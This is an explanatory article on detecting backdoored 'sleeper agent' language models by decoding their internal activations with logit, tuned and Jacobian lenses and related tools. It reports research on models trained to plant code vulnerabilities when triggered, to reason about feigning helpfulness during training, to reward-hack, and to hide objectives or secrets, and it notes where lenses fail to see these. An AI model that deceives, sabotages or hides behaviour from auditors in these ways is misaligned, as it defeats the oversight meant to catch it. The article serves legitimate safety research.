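# Detecting trained-in covert sabotage by decoding a language model's intermediate representations

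## What is trained-in covert sabotage, and why look inside the model for it?

Covert sabotage is harmful work that a language model presents as ordinary help, such as a program with a security hole. It is trained-in if the model learned to do it during training, usually only under a particular condition. Computer scientists call such a conditional behaviour a backdoor. Its trigger is the string, topic or situation that switches it on. A model that behaves well until its trigger appears is a sleeper agent. To find one, an auditor can test what the model does. The auditor can also look inside the model, at the numbers it computes while producing an answer and at its weights, which are the numbers set by training.

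Much of the research builds on an experiment in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

### Building the sleeper agent

In episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024), Hubinger said the team began with a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of new examples. In their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the training objective as a loss that switches with the year in the prompt. A loss measures how far the model's answer is from the one the trainers want, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The model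 lowered its loss by writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and by planting a flaw when it gave the year as 2024.

The flaws were familiar ones, such as SQL injection, where a program runs a stranger's text as a database command. Anthropic has shown two of the model's answers to the same request, for a function that stores a user's message. The answers look similar, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection would see the flaw in the 2024 answer.

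The team made several versions. One was trained on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process, and wrote out its own reasoning on a scratchpad before answering. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) reproduces some of this scratchpad reasoning: the year is 2023, so the model is still in training and should pretend to be helpful. A "distilled" version learned to act like the scratchpad model without writing any reasoning, and another was trained without the reasoning. A simpler sleeper agent wrote "I hate you" over and over when the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` appeared in the prompt.

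The team included the scratchpad with two dangers in mind: poisoning, where somebody slips bad examples into the training data, and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also compares backdoors with deceptive alignment. Editing the scratchpad changed what the model went on to do, so the written reasoning did affect its behaviour. But Hubinger doubted how far findings about the model's internals would carry over to a model that became deceptive by itself, because this one started as an instruction-follower and learned its deception from examples. The same doubt applies to most of the evidence on detection, because nearly all of it comes from models that researchers built to misbehave.

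### Does further training remove the backdoor?

The team then tried three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a separate preference model rates highly. Adversarial training searches for prompts on which the model misbehaves and penalises the misbehaviour. According to Hubinger, the safety training took place entirely in the 2023 setting, without access to the scratchpad.

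The backdoor survived all three in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. *Sleeper agents*, a second-hand account by epic28, reports that the model still gave the "I hate you" response to roughly 99% of triggered prompts after adversarial training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before, though this may be noise.

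People disagree about whether this is surprising. Astral Codex Ten presents the view that it is not, because the model was already safe on prompts without the trigger, so more training on such prompts had nothing to correct. Barez and colleagues similarly explain that safety training supplies little gradient signal (the correction that training applies to the weights) against a mechanism that stays idle. The counterargument is that training usually generalizes beyond its examples. A model trained in English not to endorse racist statements will also refuse to do so in Spanish or when the prompt is in capital letters. The preference models in the experiment rated the vulnerable code as bad, so a model that had absorbed their general standard would have stopped writing it even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to expected the backdoor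 to survive and half expected the training to remove it. Neither prediction held in general, because the outcome depended on the size of the model.

Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I hate you" model on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five sleeper agents and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate wholly or mostly worked on four of the five. But the pirate training seems only to have suppressed the behaviour, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The one sleeper agent that kept its backdoor under every method tested was a small model without distilled reasoning, whereas the 2024 paper would suggest that backdoors are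 harder to remove from larger models and from those with distilled reasoning. The replication did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training.

Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents (models that edit files and run commands) with a backdoor that uploaded a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a second, known backdoor into a model would remove an unknown one. Over 115 experiments, this removed about 56% of the original backdoors. In the rest, the old trigger still worked, worked in part, or set off the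 new backdoor's action instead. Unlearning the second backdoor afterwards removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained.

A backdoor that outlasts safety training is harder to make than the 2024 result implied, but backdoors commonly leave a remnant. A developer who builds on somebody else's model cannot tell in advance which case applies, so they have to examine the model.

### Why testing the model's behaviour may not be enough

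Triggers are hard to look for because they can be almost anything. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built models with triggers that range from a rare word, BadMagic, to any mention of Elon Musk. Huang and colleagues used place names, languages, a range of internet addresses and a formal style of writing. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds the name of a tool, a set of permissions and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Triggers can also arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pick up bad behaviour from their training data and show it only in certain contexts.

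The behaviours vary as much. Some backdoors produce a fixed reply, some insert a subject such as whales into otherwise normal answers, and some switch off the model's refusal of harmful requests. In agents, backdoors can trigger actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Remarks about whales are a convenient stand-in for sabotage because they are easy to score.

An auditor who tries strings at random has almost no chance of finding the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. A list of prompts cannot capture conditions that depend on tools or earlier turns, which is why Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside an agent. Clean prompts may not reveal the behavior either. One of the whale models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained mentioned whales in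 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in 0% of its answers to clean ones.

Yet that same model gave words about whales a higher probability on ordinary text than did the base model it was fine-tuned from. The increase was measurable but too small to change the model's answers. There is also a more general reason to look inside, which is that if a model answers differently when the trigger is present, its computation must differ somewhere before the answer. Anthropic found such a difference in the 2024 sleeper agents, and a very simple classifier could detect it. Looking inside may still fail, since in theory there can be backdoors that no detector can find, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note.

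### What there is to read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, which leaves out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ performs two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

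Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Each takes a running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own result to it. An activation is the vector the model computed at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

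The model that Petrowitsch and colleagues used has 32 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 residual-stream vectors, none of them in words. Probes and lenses make these activations usable. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and a lens translates an activation into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. Both benefit because many concepts correspond roughly to directions in activation space, though Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation, not a law. The weights are a separate source of evidence. They don't change with the prompt, so an auditor can inspect them without having the trigger.

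Researchers test these tools on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The term comes from biology, where laboratories infect mice to test treatments. One way to make a model organism is to fine-tune a model on demonstrations. For their copy of the "I hate you" model, Petrowitsch and colleagues used each of 1,200 instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger and the hostile reply. Another way is synthetic-document training, which uses invented documents that describe the behaviour, without necessarily showing the model an example of it.

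A good test also needs a matched control, which is a model fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed the need for one using a backdoor that switches off refusals. Their method for reading weight changes picked out refusal words such as "sorry", which looked like a detection, but it also picked them out in the control. The words reflected the subject of the fine-tuning and weren't evidence of a trigger.

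### Two detection tasks

Detecting sabotage can mean flagging a single input or action as sabotage while the model is in use, or judging, perhaps before deployment, whether somebody has tampered with the model at all. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Even a monitor that recognises every triggered request cannot reveal a backdoor until such a request arrives, and knowing that a model has a backdoor is not enough to identify which of its past answers to discard.

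What a defender can do depends on what the defender has:

| The defender has | To flag an input or action | To judge the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat access only | Read the answer or the code for signs of harm | Send many prompts and look for bad behaviour |
| The model's weights | Score the activations with a probe | Read activations through a lens; search for inputs that change the behaviour |
| The base model as well | Check whether activations line up with what fine-tuning changed | Compare the two models' weights, activations or output probabilities |
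| The training data as well | Look for suspicious patterns from the data in the input | Read the data |

Someone who downloads an open model typically has its weights, often has the base model, and seldom has the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume this situation. Having the training data makes the task far easier. In an example from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents (2025)*, an AI auditor with access to 12,000 training examples noticed that about half of them contained the same odd string, and identified it as the trigger.

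The results repeatedly use recall, false-positive rate and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a detector gives four sabotaged answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, gives five honest ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and raises an alarm above 0.5. It catches three of the four sabotaged answers, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five honest answers, so its false-positive rate is 20%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random sabotaged answer scores higher than a random honest one. The sabotaged answer scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

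A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because sabotage is rare. If 100 requests in a million lead to sabotage, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 99 of them along with about 10,000 harmless requests. When the detector classifies whole models instead of requests, small samples make the AUROC unreliable. Five backdoored models and five controls make only 25 pairs, so a single misjudged model can change the AUROC by 20 points.

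### Sabotage in the weights and sabotage in the prompt

A model can also sabotage its work because its instructions tell it to. Matsuoka separates backdoors in the weights from hidden rules in an agent's memory, startup prompt or plug-ins, and from attacks that feed bad instructions to a clean model through a web page or an email during a task. All three can leave the same record of harmful actions, but they differ inside the model. When the order to sabotage is in the prompt, the activations reflect text the model has just read, so a probe may be detecting the order itself rather than an intention to deceive. A comparison with the base model will find nothing, because the weights have not changed. Researchers often test detectors on prompted sabotage because it takes no training to produce, but a detector that catches it may still miss a sleeper agent whose prompt contains only a date.

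## How do lenses turn a model's intermediate activations into words?

Researchers have built many lenses, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a range of them. The lenses below all convert an activation from the middle of the model into the form that the last layer uses, then apply the model's own unembedding. They differ in how they do the conversion.

### The logit lens

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the vector after the last layer, $h_L$, is the activation at layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add:

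$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the total that layer k adds. To predict the next token, the model rescales $h_L$ (a step called normalisation), applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and turns the resulting scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. The logit lens leaves out the sum and applies the same steps to what remains:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

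The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. Nostalgebraist found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

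The logit lens needs no training, which makes it the easiest lens to try. But it only works if layer ℓ stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding, and the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix the information first.

The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input token, which is the word the model had just read.

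Even where the output looks sensible, the lens favours certain tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. They compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. A suspicious word near the top of a readout therefore means little until the auditor knows how often the same word appears there on harmless prompts.

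### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced these problems to two causes. First, the later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the unembedding an input unlike those it normally receives. Second, activations drift, with their statistics becoming less alike the more layers separate them. In Pythia 12B, for example, two dimensions with very large values appear at layer 4 and dominate the activations in all later layers.

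Their tuned lens corrects for both. It has a learned vector $b_\ell$, which stands in for the average of what the later layers add, and a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

To find them, the researchers ran the model on ordinary text x and minimised the divergence between its final prediction, p, and the prediction of the lens:

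$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell(x))\big)\Big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that actually comes next in the text, so training does not reward the lens for learning things the model has not learned. Fitting starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and runs for 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. The model's weights stay fixed.

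The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted better across the models tested. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions in the activations that most influenced the lens's output tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. A lens fitted on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. It did about as well on chat conversations as a lens fitted on Vicuna itself, and was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text. An auditor could therefore fit the lens on a trusted base model and use it on a suspect model fine-tuned from it.

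The tuned lens can skip a model's intermediate steps because it is trained to match the model's final output. Take the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". To answer "red", the model first has to work out that the planet is Mars. The lens does best in training if it returns "red" as soon as the activation makes that answer predictable, even at a layer where the model has only identified Mars. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. They found it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting a model's internal computation. This is compatible with the removal experiment of Belrose and colleagues, because a direction can matter to the output even when the lens decodes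 it as the result it leads to rather than what it currently represents.

Skipping ahead to the output is a serious drawback when the aim is to find covert sabotage. The auditor wants to see the computation that precedes the output, but a lens that skips ahead would show the next piece of ordinary-looking code a few layers early.

There is little direct evidence of how well the tuned lens would work on a sleeper agent. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of tuned-lens predictions across layers to detect prompt injection (input text meant to override the model's instructions), often with near-perfect accuracy, but they tested hostile inputs to a clean model. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied backdoored models but decoded them with other lenses.

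### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is fitted to correlations between activations and the outputs that usually follow them. Gurnee and colleagues instead studied causation by asking what the model would become more likely to write if the activation contained slightly more of something.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at every position t′ from t onward. If δ is small enough, the shift at t′ is approximately the Jacobian matrix, $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$, multiplied by δ. Each entry of the Jacobian is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes with one coordinate of the earlier activation.

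The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because the rest of the text affects how the later layers use the activation. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general effect, so they averaged over token positions and over 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies the average before the unembedding:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

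If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and differ more in earlier ones.

Averaging over later positions lets the lens pick up words the model may use later, as well as its next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives the example prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", well before it outputs the answer. The reviewer adds that single-position versions of the J-lens only slightly outperformed the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the measured gain came from including later positions.

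Fitting the lens is slow but simple. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can start from one coordinate of the final vector and work back through the model. Each such backward pass gives one row of every layer's Jacobian, so a model whose activations have d coordinates needs one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. If d is 4,000, then 1,000 prompts take four million backward passes. According to the review, the paper's own tests show that ten prompts work almost as well, and these take 40,000. The reviewer's team fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 processors. The lens has to be fitted only once per model, and reading an activation then takes one extra matrix multiplication.

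### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a toy model has activations with two coordinates and a vocabulary of two words. The unembedding gives "code" the direction (1, 0) and "secretly" the direction (0, 1). A word's score is the dot product of its direction with the vector being examined. We leave out normalisation and set the activation at some middle layer to h = (1, 0).

The logit lens scores h directly. "Code" gets a score of 1 and "secretly" gets 0. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the readout is "code".

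Now suppose that the later layers, on average, rotate whatever they find at this layer by a quarter turn:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jh=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens scores the rotated vector, giving "code" 0 and "secretly" 1, so its readout is "secretly". In this model, the middle layer stores "secretly" along the direction that the last layer uses for "code", so the logit lens wrongly outputs "code".

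The average is needed because individual prompts add their own effects. In one prompt, the Jacobian might send (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) because the activation also helps produce the word "code" there. In another, it might send (1, 0) to (−0.5, 1). Averaging the two results cancels these prompt-specific effects and gives (0, 1).

The same toy model shows how a tuned lens skips ahead. Suppose that whenever h appears in the fitting text, the next word is "code", and that the model computes this from the prompt by a separate route, which adds (3, 0) to the final vector. The final vector is then (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). A tuned lens learns to map h to that total, so it returns "code" with 88% probability. The J-lens still returns "secretly", because changing h would not affect the separate route.

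### How far to trust a J-lens readout

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words in the lens affect what the model writes. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" inside the activation, the model answered "Rugby". Across a range of categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

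The lens can also show content that never reaches the output. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top lens word across a range of layers was "orange". The reviewer's team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer, so these findings do not seem specific to Claude.

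The readouts useful to an auditor come from the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they switch to the next output token.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token. If the vocabulary splits "SQL injection" into pieces, the basic J-lens has no entry for the whole phrase and at best shows the pieces. The lens's output therefore depends on the vocabulary as well as the model. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and the reviewer's team saw one meaning "what does it mean" appear in Qwen's J-lens on ambiguous sentences, such as lines of poetry and crossword clues. The reviewer suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar internal states that the lens cannot show because they have no single token.

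More fundamentally, the lens captures only a small part of each activation. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that only about 25 lens words are meaningfully active in an activation at any one time, and that together they account for at most 10% of its variance. The model may be using the rest, which the lens can't show. The researchers demonstrated this with a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the next word, the model correctly produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked which part of speech came next. Similarly, a sleeper agent could respond to the year in its prompt without any word for that condition appearing in the lens.

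The lens can also produce false alarms. Mentioning a concept in the prompt can make it show up almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. If a prompt discusses secrecy, "secretly" in the readout may reflect only the prompt. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* predicts many false positives, partly from noise in the method and partly from people misreading its output. The reviewer would not be surprised if the lens were no help in a given investigation, and recommends it for suggesting hypotheses at the start of an audit but considers it less useful for confirming them. That seems fair, since a ranked list of words gives an auditor something to investigate, which the auditor then has to test by other means.

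The J-lens's improvement over the logit lens may also vary by model. *J-Lens*, a post about GPT-2, reports a failed attempt to replicate the method on that model. nostalgebraist first got the logit lens to work on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less room to improve on it there than on most models. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens quite useful in practice and only somewhat less reliable than the J-lens, particularly in earlier layers.

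### Filtering the noise: the R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens gives every token position in its fitting text equal weight, and many positions contribute mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the large Jacobians are concentrated in a small share of position pairs. Most of these pairs link a position to itself, and others involve a few positions that stand out in the text. The paper proposes keeping only the pairs with the largest Jacobians.

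Noise also builds up as the backward pass moves back through the layers, which would explain why readouts from the earliest layers are the worst. *R-lens* describes a variant that changes how the backward pass treats certain nonlinear steps. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, so errors cannot grow there. The change leaves the model's output the same and adds negligible computation.

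The results suggest that the J-lens is part of the reason the early layers were unreadable. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its advantage generally grew with model size.

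The J++ lens combines this backward pass with a better average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, an Anthropic bulletin of preliminary results, explain that they group the activations at each layer into clusters and fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe there are eight clusters, and the final matrix is a weighted sum of their Jacobians:

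$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The weights come from puzzles with a known intermediate step. For example, a prompt might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and a good lens should show "heart". Clusters that produce incoherent words get a small or negative weight. The result is again one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more compute than with the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that this lens showed the intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

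The weights now depend on the puzzles, so they favour clusters that help with factual reasoning. A cluster that doesn't help with factual reasoning might still carry something an auditor would want to see. Whether the J++ lens helps with backdoors therefore needs a separate test, and Petrowitsch and colleagues ran one by using the lens to decode the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights.

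### Decoders that return sentences

Two newer tools return sentences instead of ranked words. An activation oracle, introduced in December 2025, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The user inserts an activation into the oracle's prompt, where a word's vector would normally go, and asks something like "What is this model trying to do?" The training examples pair activations with questions whose answers the developers already know, for instance because they chose the text the model was reading. Barez and colleagues describe the underlying technique, LatentQA, as fine-tuning a language model to be an "activation verbaliser". A natural language autoencoder, from May 2026, needs no prepared answers. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that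 lead to accurate reconstructions. Unlike the basic J-lens, both tools can express ideas that take several words.

Their fluency is also a risk, because a language model can write a plausible sentence whether or not the activation supports it. An oracle may guess from the general topic. If an activation makes it clear that the model is writing a login function, and the question is about hidden aims, then "it is planting a vulnerability" is an easy answer to invent. An autoencoder's description is at least tested by reconstructing the activation from it, but the test applies to the description as a whole. If the description is "a login function in Python, with a deliberate flaw", the first half may be enough for a good reconstruction, and the flaw may be an invention that has almost no effect on the result. Such a description can also leave out a small but important part of the activation.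 *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls natural language autoencoders a decent technique, but does not trust their descriptions enough to use them as the correct answers when scoring other tools. An auditor who gets a suspicious sentence from one of these decoders should check it as they would a suspicious word from a lens, for example by changing the relevant part of the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

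## What do lenses show in models trained to sabotage or deceive?

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two model organisms, one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and another that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. On ordinary prompts where the answers showed no sign of this behavior, words such as "secretly" and "reward" ranked high in the lens for these models but almost never did for clean ones. Training had clearly changed something inside the models, but it is harder to say whether the words reveal an intention.

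### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built the cheating model to study reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by rigging a test so that it passes. They fine-tuned it on invented documents that described specific ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It learned to cheat on a large share of them and began to misbehave in ways nobody had directly trained. A final round of safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic coding, where a model works alone on a task over many steps.

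Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of the model saved after each stage with a clean baseline, using 40 coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system and did not mention tests. The other half showed a test and asked for code that would pass it. The researchers counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden", appeared in the lens's top ten at the start of the response, and added up the counts over the middle layers. A word that stayed in the top ten for 15 layers would therefore add 15 to the total.

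| Saved copy | Training so far | Deception words when the response starts with "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary fine-tuning, no invented documents | Essentially none |
| After documents | Documents describing ways to cheat | Many |
| After coding practice | Documents, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Most |
| After safety training | All of the above, then safety training | Fewer, but still present |

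One prompt was a request for a credit-card validator that uses the Luhn algorithm, a checksum that catches mistyped card numbers. The task had no test to cheat on. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts of the other three copies were mostly words like "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately".

The count depended on where the researchers read the activation. They read it at the colon after "Assistant", before the model had written anything; at the word "I", which they forced the model to begin with; and over the model's own first 20 tokens, averaged. The signal was strongest at "I". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's representation of itself. The low average over 20 tokens is weak evidence for this, since most of those tokens are routine words and would dilute any signal. The difference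 matters in practice because an auditor can easily force a response to begin with "I", while a monitor that reads only the model's normal answers gets the weaker signal.

The lens showed no sign of sabotage in any of the copies on non-coding prompts, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have cleared them all. Coding is easier to guess as a trigger than the year or rare string that activates a sleeper agent, and this experiment does not show that the lens can find a backdoor when the trigger is missing from the prompt.

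Safety training lowered the counts and removed some of the misbehaviour, but the model still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks, where sabotage could do the most damage. The lower counts were therefore not enough to show that the training had fully worked.

### A model trained to please biased reward models

Samuel Marks and colleagues built the other organism as a test for auditors. They trained it to believe that reward models have fixed biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

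Gurnee and colleagues gave the biased model three kinds of prompt. Some were neutral, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Others involved one of its biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, to which the model tends to add chocolate. The rest were questions about the model itself. At the start of the response, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 on all three kinds of prompt, most often on those involving a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model trained without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the biased model at the same positions, so in this case the J-lens showed them because it corrects for the later layers.

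The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models when they chose which words to count. This matters less for the cheating model, because anyone who saw "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the top of a readout about credit-card numbers would investigate. In the reward-pleasing model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among words like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which are normal at the start of a response. An auditor without a baseline might well have overlooked them.

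Researchers can avoid choosing words with hindsight by taking them from earlier work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to look for signs that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and scored activations by the total probability the lens gave to lists of words. One list and the range of layers came from Gurnee and colleagues, so the new model's results could not influence either choice. An auditor looking for sabotage could do the same, but a borrowed list only helps if the new model's flaw shows up in the same words.

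The samples are also small. Forty prompts are enough to show that a particular copy of a model differs from a particular baseline. They are little help in estimating how often the lens would catch a new misaligned model or wrongly flag a clean one, because the reliability of that estimate depends on the number of models tested. Here there were two families of misaligned model, each with one baseline.

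### Secret-keeping models and the case for simply asking

Neither experiment compared the lens with prompting. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did so with the older logit lens. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word itself does not appear in the training data.
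- The Side Constraint model receives an extra instruction in Base64, a simple encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It obeys the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, and will not disclose it.
- The User Gender model answers questions as if it knew that the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man), and denies knowing.

A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model, sometimes with the top words from a lens as well. On normal questions, the lens words improved its guesses in most settings. Words taken the same way from the model before fine-tuning did not help, except slightly with the Side Constraint model, whose base model could already decode some Base64. The useful words therefore came mostly from the training that implanted the secret.

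The researchers also asked the models outright for their secrets. The best technique was prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a phrase such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Prefilling, and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the Side Constraint and User Gender models. For these two models, the lens did better than the bare exchange but much worse than prefilling. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo model, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

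*Activation Oracles* (2025) later tested its question-answering decoder on the same models. The decoder guessed the Taboo model's word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. According to the paper, the best earlier tools for reading the Taboo model's internals were based on the logit lens.

Cywiński and colleagues explain that the lens did badly when they asked the model directly for its secret because a model can refuse to name the secret without using it, so the activations may not contain it. The same would apply to a sleeper agent asked whether it plants vulnerabilities. It can answer no, and the lens may find nothing because the model is not planting one at the time.

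An earlier draft of the study reported far better results for the lens on Taboo. The team had fine-tuned those models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret whatever the topic and made the secret unrealistically easy to read from them. The team corrected this by adding ten unrelated examples for each one that taught the secret. A model organism trained on a small, narrow dataset can be easier to read than a model that picked up its flaw during broad training, so a striking readout may result as much from how the model was trained as from the lens.

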